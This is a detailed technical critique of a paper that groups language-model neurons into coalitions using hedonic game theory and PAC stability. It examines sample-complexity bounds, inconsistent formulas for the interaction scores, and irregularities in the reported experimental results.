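The guarantee covers only coalitions drawn from D, which can make it very weak. In the six-neuron game with a preference for smaller coalitions, suppose a coin flip decides whether each neuron is in a sampled coalition. A coalition blocks the partition that leaves every neuron alone only if each member's favourite is also a member. Only five of the 64 subsets satisfy this: {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {1,2,4,5,6} and all six. The probability of drawing one of them is 7.8%, so with ε = 0.1 the partition counts as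 PAC-stable, even though it contains none of the groups.

This gets worse as the game grows. With twenty neurons in ten pairs of mutual favourites, a random coalition blocks the same partition only if it splits none of the ten pairs, which happens about 0.1% of the time. PAC stability for neurons therefore depends heavily on which coalitions the analyst samples. If nearly all of them contain half the layer, PAC stability does almost nothing to rule out a small group that would do better by itself.

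For top-responsive games, Sliwinski and Zick use a version of top-cover that estimates the choice sets:

1. Discard the sampled coalitions that include players already removed.
2. For each remaining player, find the sampled coalition that it values most.
3. Take the members common to all sampled coalitions with the same choice set for that player. Fresh samples shrink this estimate further.
4. Follow the links between players and remove the smallest collection, as before.

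With the +6 and −1 formula, neuron 1 values {1,2,5} at 5 and {1,2,4,6} at 4. Both values are positive, so both coalitions contain neuron 1's favourite, which must be neuron 2 because it is the only other member they share. The method relies on this kind of information to tell whether a coalition scores higher because its choice set is better or only because it is smaller.

### How many samples are enough

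Sliwinski and Zick prove that their algorithm works with

m = (2n⁴ + 2n³) × ⌈(1/ε) log(2n³/δ)⌉

samples, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For six players with ε and δ both at 0.1, this is 254,016 samples, although there are only 63 non-empty coalitions. For a layer of 14,336 neurons, it is about 27 quintillion. The bound is enough to show that the problem is polynomial, but it's useless as a plan for an experiment.

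A much better bound came from Jha and Zick (2019), in *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts*. They call a partition consistent if none of the sampled coalitions blocks it. Any algorithm that always finds a consistent partition needs only about

(c/ε) × [n log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

samples, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the game. For fixed ε and δ, this grows in proportion to n. For the same layer with ε and δ at 0.1, it comes to about 330,000 times c. The paper gives no value for c, so this isn't a precise number of experiments, but it is many orders of magnitude closer to something a researcher could run.

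The proof depends on how many coalitions a game can "shatter". A game shatters a set of coalitions if, for every way of labeling each one as blocking or not blocking, some partition produces exactly those labels. The larger the sets a game can shatter, the more samples a learner needs to rule out an accidental fit.

Suppose a game shatters a set of coalitions, and pick one of them, S. Then there is a partition that S doesn't block but all the others do. Since S doesn't block it, some member i of S likes its current coalition at least as much as S. The others all block it, so i strictly prefers each of them that contains i to its current coalition. So of the coalitions in the set that contain i, S is the one i likes least. Each player can have only one least-liked coalition, so the set has at most n coalitions.

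This argument doesn't depend on what the preferences look like, so the bound holds for every class of hedonic game. Finding a consistent partition is harder. To check whether a sampled coalition blocks a partition, we need to know how much its members value the coalitions the partition puts them in, and those coalitions may not be in the sample.

### What samples can't settle

Sliwinski and Zick explain why learning the players' preferences first and then calculating a stable partition can fail. The learned preferences are reliable only for coalitions like those in the sample, and the calculated partition may consist of different ones. The method works if the learned values never overestimate the coalitions in the proposed partition.

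The ring of five shows that no method works for additively separable games in general. Suppose D draws only the five neighbouring pairs. The samples show that each player values one neighbour at 2 and the other at 1, but not how much players value non-neighbours. If players value non-neighbours at −4, the core is empty, and every partition is blocked by at least one of the five pairs. If they value them at zero or more, the coalition of everyone is stable. Samples from D are the same in both games, so no algorithm can determine from them whether to propose a partition or report an empty core.

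Fioravanti and colleagues extended these results to more classes of game. Learning the preferences and learning a stable partition turn out to be separate problems:

| Class of game | How a player rates a coalition | Can we learn the preferences? | Can we learn a stable partition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additively separable | Sum of its values for the other members | Yes | No |
| Fractional | That sum divided by the coalition's size | Yes | No |
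| W-games | By the member it likes least | Yes | No |
| Anonymous | By size alone | Yes | No |
| B-games | By the member it likes most, then smaller size | Yes | Yes, if values are informative |
| Friends and enemies | By the numbers of friends and enemies | Yes | Yes |
| Top-responsive | By its choice set, then smaller size | No | Yes, if values are informative |
| Bottom-responsive | By the subsets it most wants to avoid | No | Yes, if we know how it values being alone |

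"Learn" here means learn from a polynomial number of samples, whatever distribution they are drawn from. Some of the negative results depend on distributions in which most coalitions never appear, as in the ring. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that a stable partition for a W-game becomes learnable if every coalition has some chance of appearing in the sample, but find that this result doesn't easily extend to other classes of games.

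Limiting which coalitions can form also makes the problem easier. *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions* (Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick, 2019) places the players on a graph and allows only connected groups. If the graph has no cycles, about (n/ε) log(n/δ) samples are enough to find a PAC stable partition, or around 1.7 million for a layer of 14,336 neurons with ε and δ at 0.1. The algorithm needs only the players' rankings of the sampled coalitions, not numerical values. Finding an exactly stable partition on such a graph is computationally intractable even when all the preferences are known, so accepting PAC stability makes the problem substantially easier.

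This result fails if the graph has even one cycle. Suppose that three players are all connected and the samples contain only the pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3}, ranked in a circle as in the earlier three-player game. If the players like being alone best, a partition that resists all three pairs must leave someone alone. If they like being all together best, only the coalition of everyone resists the pairs. The samples are identical in both cases, so an algorithm can't use them to determine which partition to choose. A layer's graph has a cycle whenever three neurons all interact with one another.

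All these results assume that the sampled values are exact, but interaction scores between neurons are estimates. Trivedi and Hemachandra (2021), in *Noise Robust Core-stable Coalitions of Hedonic Games*, study values multiplied by random noise. If a partition resists 95% of coalitions according to the noisy values, and the noise preserves the relevant comparisons with probability 0.9, it resists at least 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, according to the true values. Even with two players and two possible noise levels, the partition that looks stable may have only a 62% chance of being the truly stable one. Their model applies the same noise factor to all members of a coalition. Errors in neuron scores can differ from pair to pair, so they could change a neuron's ranking of its partners in ways that the model doesn't cover.

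## The Hedonic Neurons method

Chowdhury and colleagues combine interaction scores with the theory of hedonic games to split a layer of a language model into coalitions of neurons. They fine-tune a model, score pairs of neurons, run a sampled version of the top-cover algorithm on the scores, and match the coalitions in one layer with those in the next. The paper's formulas don't always agree with one another or with the surrounding text. The most important formula, taken literally, gives every pair of neurons a score of zero.

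### Rerankers and low-rank updates

The models are rerankers, which sort the candidate documents that a search engine has found with a fast method. A reranker processes the query together with each document and gives that document a single score. Chowdhury and colleagues adapted three open models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, to queries and passages from MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches.

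They also trained versions to predict two simple statistics instead of relevance. One, the covered query term ratio, is the share of the query's distinct words that occur in the document. If the query is "cheap flights Paris" and the document contains only the last two words, the ratio is 2/3. The other is how often the query's words occur, relative to the document's length. Earlier work had found traces of both in rerankers, and Chowdhury and colleagues hoped such narrow tasks would limit polysemanticity.

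They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps a weight matrix W frozen and adds a low-rank update:

W̃ = W + (α/r) A Bᵀ

Here α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is 8. For LLaMA's up matrix, A and B together contain about 147,000 trainable numbers, compared with 59 million frozen ones. The updates cover only the MLPs in layers 7 to 14, where a preliminary analysis had found the strongest task-specific activity. (The main text gives three passes over the training data. An appendix gives one pass for relevance and 0.3 for the two statistics.)

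At rank 8, Bᵀh is a list of only eight numbers, and each neuron's up value changes by its own weighted sum of them. The gate values change in the same way, using another eight numbers. LoRA therefore makes thousands of neurons change in a coordinated way, so coordinated change alone is poor evidence that particular neurons form a group.

To ablate a neuron, Chowdhury and colleagues restore its weights from before fine-tuning, so the method looks for groups only in what fine-tuning added.

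### Two scores for a pair

The first score, Orthogonal-Co-Activation (OCA), needs no ablation:

OCA(i, j) = (1 − |cos(d_i, d_j)|) × ρ(a_i, a_j)

As before, d_i is neuron i's column of W_down, the direction in which it writes. ρ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations across inputs. The score favors neurons that are active together but write in different directions, because they may supply complementary parts of one feature. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 score 0.8 if their columns are at right angles, 0.4 if the angle is 60 degrees, and 0 if the columns are parallel.

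OCA doesn't fit Chowdhury and colleagues' interpretation of positive scores as synergy and negative scores as redundancy. Perfect duplicates have parallel columns and a correlation of 1, so they score zero. Two neurons get a negative score only if they tend to be active on different inputs, which hardly makes them redundant. The first factor may also have little effect. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of LLaMA's hidden vector, typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so OCA is close to plain correlation unless the trained columns are far from random.

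The second score, Pairwise Ablation Synergy (PAS), is the pairwise interaction with all other neurons intact, averaged over inputs:

PAS(i, j) = E[s − s(−i) − s(−j) + s(−i, −j)]

Here s is the model's score for an input, s(−i) is the score with neuron i ablated, and s(−i, −j) is the score with neurons i and j both ablated.

Measuring this directly for a whole layer would take about 103 million joint ablations per input, so Chowdhury and colleagues approximate it with derivatives:

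PAS(i, j) ≈ E[(∂²s / ∂a_i ∂a_j) × Δa_i × Δa_j]

Δa_i is how much fine-tuning changed neuron i's activation. The second derivative measures how much one neuron's effect depends on the other's activation.

The score s is layer-local. Chowdhury and colleagues copy the readout that normally turns the model's last hidden vector into a relevance score, and apply it directly after the layer under study. They want to find neurons that are synergistic where the coalition forms, before later layers process their output.

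### From scores to coalitions

A neuron's utility in a coalition is the average of its scores with its three best partners there. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw a size between 2 and 10, then draw that many neurons at random. Repeat this to build up a large sample of coalitions.
2. For each neuron, find the sampled coalition that gives it the highest utility, and note its three best partners in it.
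3. Draw an arrow from each neuron to those partners.
4. Find a group in which every neuron can reach every other by following arrows, and which no arrow leaves. Make it a coalition.
5. Remove its members and repeat with the remaining neurons until every neuron has a coalition.

The paper calls the group in step 4 a closed sink component. Suppose neuron 1's best sampled coalition is {1,2,5,9,12}, and its scores with neurons 2, 5, 9 and 12 are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Its utility is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.27, and it points to neurons 2, 9 and 5. If those three also point only to members of {1,2,5,9}, the four neurons form a coalition. If neuron 9 points to neuron 30, the four are not a closed group, and any coalition that contains them must also contain neuron 30 and the neurons it points to. Through such chains, samples of at most ten neurons can produce much larger coalitions. Chowdhury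 and colleagues report finding a coalition of more than 150 neurons in each layer.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of a sampled coalition | 2 to 10 neurons |
| Coalitions sampled | 800,000 |
| Coalitions kept | 80,000 |
| Partners per neuron | up to 3 |
| ε and δ | 0.1 each |

The algorithm took 90 minutes with OCA and 280 minutes with PAS on four high-end graphics processors. It puts each neuron in exactly one coalition, which Chowdhury and colleagues list as a limitation because a polysemantic neuron may belong in several.

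### Following coalitions between layers

To track coalitions through the network, Chowdhury and colleagues define an "interaction mass" between a coalition C in one layer and a coalition C′ in the next:

M(C, C′) = [1 / (|C| |C′|)] × Σ(p in C) Σ(q in C′) (|W_up[q,p]| + |W_gate[q,p]|) × A_p

The weights belong to the later layer, and A_p is an average absolute activation. The formula is supposed to measure how strongly the neurons in C′ take input from the neurons in C.

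The formula's indices are inconsistent as printed. Column p of W_up corresponds to an entry of the hidden vector, but the members of C are MLP neurons, and there are more neurons than entries. In September 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues defined p as a neuron, which doesn't match the shape of the matrix. The ICLR version defines p as an entry of the hidden vector and adds that each coalition's output is first collected there, but gives no formula for this step. A more direct measure would multiply row q of W_up by column p of W_down, which gives how strongly neuron p's output affects neuron q's input.

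The next step is a maximum-weight matching, which pairs coalitions in the two layers so that the total interaction mass is as large as possible and no coalition has more than one partner. For each match, α is the fraction of the earlier coalition's output that goes to the later one, and β is the fraction of the later coalition's input that comes from the earlier one. These determine what happened to the coalition:

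| | High β | Low β |
|---|---|---|
| High α | Persists | Merges |
| Low α | Splits | Disappears |

The thresholds are 0.7 and 0.1, and the paper doesn't explain how it classifies values in between. The name "disappears" is also misleading, because it can apply to a coalition even when later neurons receive all of its output. For example, if the output spreads evenly over 500 coalitions in the next layer, α is 0.002 for each of them. Chowdhury and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. They point out that a layer's output also reaches every later layer directly, which the matching doesn't include.

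### Why PAS should be zero

The paper gives the layer-local score as w · h′ + b, where h′ is the vector after the layer and w and b come from the model's final readout. This score is linear in the layer's neurons, so the interaction between any two of them is zero on every input, and so is the second derivative in the approximation.

If all 103 million pairs scored zero, every neuron would be indifferent between all coalitions and every partition would be stable. The algorithm would still return groups, but it would choose them by tie-breaking rules that depend on the neurons' index numbers. In the conference abstract, Chowdhury and colleagues describe stable coalitions as groups whose joint ablation has non-additive effects, but under the printed score, every group's joint effect equals the sum of its members' effects.

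The reported scores average around 0.1 within the coalitions found with PAS, which is too far from zero and too consistent to be rounding error, so the experiments must have used something other than the printed score.

The likeliest explanation is a normalisation step. All three models rescale the final hidden vector before the readout, and if the copied readout includes this step, neurons in the same layer can interact. But such interactions may have little to do with features. Suppose that the hidden vector is (10, 0), the readout takes the first entry after dividing the vector by its length, and each of two neurons adds something only to the second entry:

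| | Neither | First neuron only | Second neuron only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add +3 and −3 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 1 | +0.08 |
| They add +3 and +3 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.958 | 0.857 | −0.06 |

Neither neuron writes anything to the entry that the readout uses. The first pair nevertheless looks synergistic, because the two contributions cancel and leave the vector's length unchanged, and the second pair looks redundant. More generally, let v be the hidden vector, and let p and q be small contributions from two neurons, both at right angles to v. The interaction is then approximately

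−(w · v)(p · q) / |v|³

If the readout is positive, a pair of neurons gets a positive score when they write in opposite directions, a negative score when they write in similar directions, and zero when they write at right angles. PAS would then depend largely on the geometry of the output columns, and its highest-scoring pairs would differ from those of OCA, which scores columns at right angles highest.

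The same question comes up in a small test on handwritten digits, where the network normalises its last hidden vector before a linear classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues write that they apply a copy of the classifier head directly to earlier layers, without mentioning the normalisation. (The players in this test are the 256 entries of the hidden vector, not MLP neurons. A linear score gives them no interactions either.)

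Other setups could also give non-zero scores. The payoff could be the model's final output, after the ablation has affected all the later layers, although Chowdhury and colleagues explicitly rule this out. It could also be a relevance score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, which is how they describe the reranker's output in an appendix. Or the ablation could affect several layers. In the September 2025 version, they describe zeroing neurons "inside the LoRA-adapted MLPs", in the plural. If this means ablating the neuron with the same index in every adapted layer, changes in earlier layers would alter the activations in later ones and create interactions, although neurons in different layers aren't related just because they share an index.

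Each of these alternatives defines a different game, so a coalition would mean something different in each. The paper links to a public code repository, and only the code that produced the results can show which game the method used.

OCA avoids the problem by not using the score, so it also contains no information about what the neurons do for the task.

### The sign of the score

The two versions of the paper also give PAS opposite signs. The ICLR formula measures what the earlier discussion of interactions called synergy, and Chowdhury and colleagues had put a minus sign in front of the same expression in September 2025. Both versions describe a positive interaction in words as a joint ablation that changes the score by more than the sum of the separate ablations. The four-neuron network shows how these fit together:

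| | A and B (both needed) | C and D (either will do) |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR formula | +1 | −1 |
| September 2025 formula | −1 | +1 |
| Joint loss | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of separate losses | 2 | 0 |
| Fits the verbal description? | No | Yes |

The description fits C and D, the redundant pair. The September 2025 formula matches this description, but under both, redundancy counts as synergy. The ICLR formula has the right sign for synergy, but it still appears next to the old description.

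The algorithm selects the highest-scoring partners for each neuron, so reversing the sign would make it select the lowest-scoring ones. Yet the two versions report identical results. The simplest explanation is that the experiments used one sign throughout and the ICLR version corrected a misprint. The evaluation metric in the September 2025 version has no minus sign, which supports this explanation.

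The definition of ablation in the synergy evaluation also changed between versions. The September 2025 version zeroes neurons' activations, while the ICLR version restores their weights from before fine-tuning. These are different games, but the reported synergy scores are identical to the last digit, so at most one of the two descriptions can be right.

The corrected formula still has a complication, because its payoff is the relevance score rather than the score's accuracy. A good reranker also has to give irrelevant documents low scores. Suppose two neurons together lower such a document's score by 1 but have no effect separately. Their PAS on that document is −1, so the method classifies them as redundant, although each needs the other. If either neuron alone were enough to cause the same drop, their PAS would be +1, and the method would classify them as synergistic. If a pair cooperates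 to raise some scores and lower others, its average PAS may be zero. Using ranking accuracy or negative error as the payoff would give the sign a consistent meaning.

### What does a neuron prefer?

The top-cover algorithm needs top-responsive preferences, which means that each player prefers the coalition with the better choice set and, if the choice sets tie, the smaller coalition. Chowdhury and colleagues state both requirements but write the utility in four different forms.

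Suppose neuron 1 has scores of +6 with neuron 2, +3 with neuron 3, −3 with neuron 4 and −6 with neuron 5. The table shows neuron 1's utility in four coalitions under each formula. The main text's formula requires exactly three partners, so the calculation for smaller coalitions uses only the partners present and still divides by three.

| Coalition | Main text: best three, divided by 3 | Appendix proof: sum of at most three | Pseudocode: best three, averaged over those present | Appendix overview: sum of all partners |
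|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 2 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 2 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

The sum of at most three partners comes closest to being top-responsive. Neuron 1 can ignore neurons 4 and 5, so its choice set in the last three coalitions is {1,2,3}, and it always prefers a coalition with a better choice set. But these three coalitions all have a utility of 9, so it doesn't prefer the smallest, and the whole-layer coalition is stable whatever the scores are. The appendix's proof that this formula is top-responsive checks only the requirement about better choice sets.

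The main text's version meets neither requirement when scores can be negative. In {1,2,3,4}, the best subset for neuron 1 is {1,2,3}, with a utility of 3. In {1,2}, the best subset is the whole coalition, with a utility of 2. Neuron 1 should therefore prefer {1,2,3,4}, but the formula gives both coalitions a value of 2 because it includes neuron 4 as one of neuron 1's three partners in the larger coalition.

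With the pseudocode's average, a neuron does best in a pair with its highest-scoring partner, because adding any lower-scoring partner reduces the average. In any coalition of three or more neurons, some two members have the highest score together. PAS and OCA are both symmetric, so both neurons would get this score if they left as a pair. Inside the coalition, each of them averages it with at least one lower score (assuming no ties), so both would gain by leaving. A core-stable partition can therefore contain only pairs and single neurons, which rules out the larger coalitions the method finds.

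Such a partition is also easy to find without top-cover, by repeatedly pairing the two neurons with the highest positive score and removing them until no positive scores remain.

An informal explanation of the algorithm uses the sum over all partners, which is an additively separable utility. In September 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues incorrectly argued that all additively separable preferences are top-responsive. They removed the argument from the ICLR version, but they still call this formula top-responsive in the overview.

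### How much the samples reveal

The PAC guarantee covers only coalitions like those sampled, and Chowdhury and colleagues describe the sampling in three ways. The main account of the algorithm draws a size at random and then neurons at random. The description of the experiments adds that they kept the 80,000 coalitions with the highest utility out of 800,000. An appendix instead draws coalitions with probability proportional to their members' average utility. (The pseudocode takes the first 80,000 suitable coalitions on its list, whatever their utility.)

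The reported sample sizes also vary. According to an appendix, the algorithm usually converged with no more than 120,000 sampled coalitions and 32,000 per round. The test on handwritten digits used 80,000 and 8,000, and the paper describes these as the same settings used for the language models.

If the draws are uniform, 80,000 samples combine each neuron with only a small part of the layer. A sampled coalition has six members on average, so a neuron in a layer of 14,336 appears in about 33 coalitions. Across these, it appears with about 200 other neurons, so the chance that they include its best partner is about 1.4%. The chance that its three best partners all appear with it in the same coalition is about one in 430 million. The partners identified for a neuron are therefore mostly the best of a small random selection, and a different sample would give different ones.

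Keeping the coalitions with the highest utility helps, because choosing from all 800,000 gives good combinations ten times as many chances to appear. But the kept coalitions no longer represent random groups, so any guarantee based on them applies to high-utility groups instead. That could be an improvement, since these groups are the most likely to break away. However, neurons with generally low scores may hardly appear in the kept sample, and the pseudocode puts any neuron missing from it in a coalition of its own.

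According to the September 2025 version, the guarantee needs on the order of n² × (1/ε) × log(n/δ) samples per round. For 14,336 neurons with ε and δ at 0.1, this is about 24 billion, or 300,000 times the number kept. The ICLR version replaces the formula with a statement that the number is polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ), so an experimenter can't use it to calculate how many samples to take.

Jha and Zick's linear bound is much more favourable, at about 330,000 samples times an unknown constant. The full 800,000 samples would be enough if the constant were below about 2.4, but 80,000 would be enough only if it were below 0.25.

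The linear bound applies only if none of the sampled coalitions blocks the final partition. The printed algorithm meets this condition if utility is the sum over at most three partners and every round uses the same samples. When the first member of any sampled coalition is placed in its final coalition, all the other members are still available. Its final coalition includes all the partners it selected from its best sampled coalition, so it is at least as well off as it would be in the sampled one, which therefore does not block the partition.

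This argument can fail with the average that the pseudocode uses. A neuron whose best sampled coalition is a pair may end up in a larger group, where weaker partners lower its average. The pseudocode also discards the samples after each round, so the final partition is not guaranteed to be stable against coalitions sampled in earlier rounds.

Where the argument holds, the guarantee means little, because a single coalition containing the whole layer also passes the test on every sample. With the pseudocode's average, the groups that would break away are specific pairs, but uniform sampling draws any given pair about once in 925 million attempts. A partition could therefore pass the test even though every coalition of three or more contains a pair that would leave.

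The method may not need sampled coalitions. Sliwinski and Zick designed their algorithm for players whose preferences are unknown, but the pseudocode here takes the complete table of pair scores as its input, so the computer can look up each neuron's three best remaining partners. With the sum over at most three partners, a small deduction per member to favour smaller coalitions, and no ties, the original top-cover algorithm would then find an exactly core-stable partition, with no ε or δ. Sampling would save work if only the pairs in sampled coalitions needed scores. The 80,000 kept coalitions contain about 1.5 million pairs, but selecting them by utility requires scoring the pairs in all 800,000 sampled coalitions, about 14 million pairs, or 13% of the layer's total.

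## What the experiments on neuron coalitions found

Chowdhury and colleagues compared their coalitions with simpler ways of grouping neurons, and the coalitions did better on every measure. The differences are large, but several can be explained without synergy, and some of the printed numbers are hard to reconcile.

### The tests and the headline numbers

The experiments cover three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B), three tasks (relevance and the two word statistics) and the MLPs in layers 7 to 14. Chowdhury and colleagues trained on 500,000 query–document pairs and tested on DL-19 and DL-20, two sets of search queries for which human judges have graded the documents.

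They divided each layer in five ways. Two used the hedonic method, with OCA (which rewards neurons that are active together but write in different directions) or PAS (which scores pairs by their interaction). The other three were baselines:

- random groups with the same sizes as the coalitions
- k-means, which sorts neurons with similar activations into a fixed number of clusters
- hierarchical clustering, which starts from single neurons and keeps merging the most similar clusters

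Both clustering methods produced the same number of groups as the hedonic method. The paper describes the input to k-means as each neuron's normalised mean activation. This is presumably a list with one mean for each input, because normalising a single number would leave only +1 or −1.

There were five measures:

- Ablation drop: how much performance falls when one group's weights return to their values from before fine-tuning.
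- Alignment: the squared correlation (R²) between a group's average activation and whichever standard search statistic matches it best.
- Prediction: how well a linear regression on all the groups' average activations predicts the target for new queries, also as R².
- Pairwise synergy: the average interaction between two members of a group.
- Ratio synergy: the sum of those interactions divided by the sum of the members' separate effects.

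The table gives the range over models and tasks for the first three measures, and the average of the nine published values for the two synergy measures. (The published prediction scores are themselves averages over the three models.)

| | Random | K-means | Hierarchical | OCA | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation drop | 0.00–0.02 | 0.02–0.04 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.06–0.10 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Alignment | 0.04–0.07 | 0.10–0.14 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.38–0.49 | 0.55–0.67 |
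| Prediction | 0.08–0.12 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.17–0.21 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Pairwise synergy | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Ratio synergy | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only the variation between three random seeds, not between queries. The DL-19 sample for the two word statistics had just 43 queries.

Chowdhury and colleagues call the coalitions reproducible. They report that the averages agree across seeds, but not that different seeds group the same neurons together. That needs a separate test, because one sample pairs each neuron with only a few of its possible partners.

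### What the coalitions look like

Each layer has about 500 coalitions of two or more neurons, covering about 14,000 neurons in total. The average coalition has 28 neurons, but about 100 are pairs and one has more than 150 members. The k-means and hierarchical clusters vary much less in size, with 20 to 45 neurons each.

The coalition sizes are uneven, but as reported they don't fit Zipf's law, which Chowdhury and colleagues say they follow, as word frequencies do. In the usual form of that law, the second-largest group is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. Five hundred coalitions covering 14,000 neurons would then include thirteen with more than 150 neurons, the largest with about 2,060. The paper reports only one with more than 150.

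Most coalitions have no clear successor in the next layer. Depending on the model, task and layer, 47–78% vanish, 17–51% split, 1–12% persist, and at most 0.5% merge. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the later MLPs mainly filter and refine features. The results are weak evidence for this, because the next layer may still receive all the output of a coalition that counts as vanished. The matching also gives each coalition at most one partner, so it can't link two coalitions to the same successor, as a merger would normally require. The experiments also lack a useful control, which would be to track random groups through the same layers.

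The paper also reports that more coalitions vanish after layer 12, which is true of LLaMA. In Mistral, however, a smaller share of coalitions vanishes in each of the last two transitions than in the one before them, on all three tasks.

The relevance analysis for Mistral and LLaMA seems to have used about 50 coalitions per layer, rather than 500. On the relevance task, 8.2% of Mistral's coalitions persist from layer 7 to layer 8, 32.7% split and 59.2% vanish, which matches 4, 16 and 29 coalitions out of 49. All fourteen sets of relevance figures for the two models fit whole numbers in this way, with totals between 37 and 67. Percentages of 500 coalitions would rarely do that. The paper doesn't mention selecting a subset.

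The other puzzle is that Pythia's percentages are almost exactly halfway between those of the other two models. On the term-frequency task, for example, 51.2% of Mistral's coalitions and 20.3% of LLaMA's split between layers 8 and 9. The midpoint is 35.8%, and Pythia's figure is 36.2%. Excluding mergers, which are all close to zero, all 63 of Pythia's figures are within a percentage point of the midpoint, and 44 are within a tenth of a point. Independent measurements on a third model would be very unlikely to fall this close to the midpoint, so the column may be a mislabelled average or estimate. Without an explanation, it shouldn't count as evidence from a third model.

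### What an ablation drop can show

The paper treats the large ablation drops as a sign that the coalitions are functionally indispensable. A toy layer helps to see what they imply about cooperation. It has 100 neurons in 25 groups of four, and each group supports one feature worth one point. We remove either one whole group or four neurons at random, and consider three ways in which a feature might depend on its neurons:

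| How the feature works | Points lost with one whole group | Points lost with four random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| AND: needs all four neurons | 1 | 3.8 |
| Additive: each neuron supplies a quarter of a point | 1 | 1 |
| OR: any one neuron is enough | 1 | about 0.000006 |

In the experiments, removing a coalition did far more damage than removing a random group of neurons of the same size. If the coalitions correspond to features, this is the pattern expected of OR features, which are redundant because any one of their neurons is enough. Removing four random neurons then does no harm unless all four come from the same group. With AND features, which need all their neurons, random removal would do more damage than removing a coalition, because the four neurons would usually come from four different groups and each loss would break a feature.

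Another possibility is that the tested coalitions contain the most important neurons. Suppose only one group of four neurons in the toy layer does anything. Removing it lowers the score by 1 point. Removing four random neurons lowers the score by 0.15 points on average if the group works as an AND, and by 0.04 if its neurons' contributions add up. The group therefore looks more important than random neurons whether or not its members interact.

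This second explanation depends on which coalitions the reported drops cover. If effects are additive and the average includes every coalition, the average drop is the total loss divided by the number of coalitions, however the neurons are divided among them. Collecting the important neurons in a few coalitions would raise the drop for those and lower it for the rest, so it can raise the average only if the average leaves out the less important coalitions.

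The relevance results suggest that it does leave some out. They use NDCG@10, which scores the top ten search results from 0 to 1 and weights higher places more, so a document counts twice as much in first place as in third. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.18 to about 0.75, a gain of 0.57. Removing one PAS coalition lowered the score by 0.14 to 0.17, or 25–30% of that gain. If effects were additive, the average drop across 500 coalitions could be at most about 0.001, even if undoing one layer's fine-tuning erased the entire gain. With 50 coalitions, the limit would be about 0.011.

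Strong dependence between coalitions could get around this limit. If each coalition were a set of backups for one step, and the reranker needed every step, removing any whole coalition would do serious damage, while removing random neurons would do almost none. But then reverting any one of 500 groups in a layer, about 100 of them only pairs of neurons, would have to erase a quarter of what the model had learned. Even then, the neurons within each coalition would be redundant. More likely, the drops come from a selection of coalitions that the paper doesn't specify.

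PAS also has a built-in tendency to group important neurons. Its approximation multiplies together the changes that fine-tuning made to two neurons' activations. If the rest of the formula is equal, two neurons that each changed by 2 score sixteen times as high as two that each changed by 0.5. The ablation then undoes those same changes, so it should do the most damage to groups of neurons that changed a lot. K-means can't group neurons this way because normalisation removes differences in size.

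Arora and colleagues found with verb forms that a fairly small number of neurons can matter a great deal, so a fairer baseline for each coalition would be a group of the same size containing the neurons that do the most damage when ablated individually. To test for synergy directly, we could compare each coalition's drop with the sum of its members' separate drops. The coalition's drop would be smaller than the sum if the members needed one another, and larger if they could replace one another. Chowdhury and colleagues report neither comparison.

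Uneven group sizes alone can't explain the result, because the random groups had the same sizes as the coalitions and did the least damage.

### Had the models learned the tasks?

For the two word statistics, performance is the average squared error, so a drop is an increase in that error. The appendix gives the errors before and after fine-tuning:

| Statistic | Model | Error before | Error after | Increase when a PAS coalition is removed |
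|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered query terms | LLaMA | 3.88 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| | Mistral | 36.92 | 10.94 | 0.13 |
| | Pythia | 1.84 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Term frequency | LLaMA | 5.06 | 4.49 | 0.10 |
| | Mistral | 38.32 | 22.23 | 0.12 |
| | Pythia | 2.24 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Both statistics lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. LLaMA and Mistral do worse than this on both tasks, even after fine-tuning. Mistral's error of 10.94 means its predictions are typically off by about 3.3.

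These may not be the final models, since the appendix describes a much shorter training run than the main text. The targets may also have been on a different scale. Poor accuracy wouldn't necessarily ruin the alignment results, because a model's outputs can rise and fall with the right answer while being far too high. But it does make the ablation results difficult to interpret. For the covered query terms, removing a coalition nearly quadruples Pythia's error but raises Mistral's by only about 1%. In absolute terms, the increases are surprisingly similar for models whose errors differ by a factor of 200.

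### The synergy scores

PAS was bound to do well on pairwise synergy, because it chooses each neuron's partners by the same quantity that the measure averages. Even if every true interaction were zero and the measured ones were pure noise, the best of 200 candidate partners would score about 2.7 standard deviations above zero. Scoring the pairs again on new inputs would remove this advantage, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

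OCA provides a more independent test because it does not use interactions. Its coalitions average 0.05, compared with 0.00 for random groups. The two confidence intervals overlap in more than half of the nine combinations of model and task.

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of 0.29 in pairwise synergy. In the appendix, this is the margin over k-means, although the values in the published table give 0.31. The same figure is described in the conclusion as the margin over the strongest baseline, but k-means is the weakest baseline on this measure, well below random groups. Against random groups, the improvement is about 0.13, and the claimed improvement in ratio synergy falls from 0.49 to a little under 0.4.

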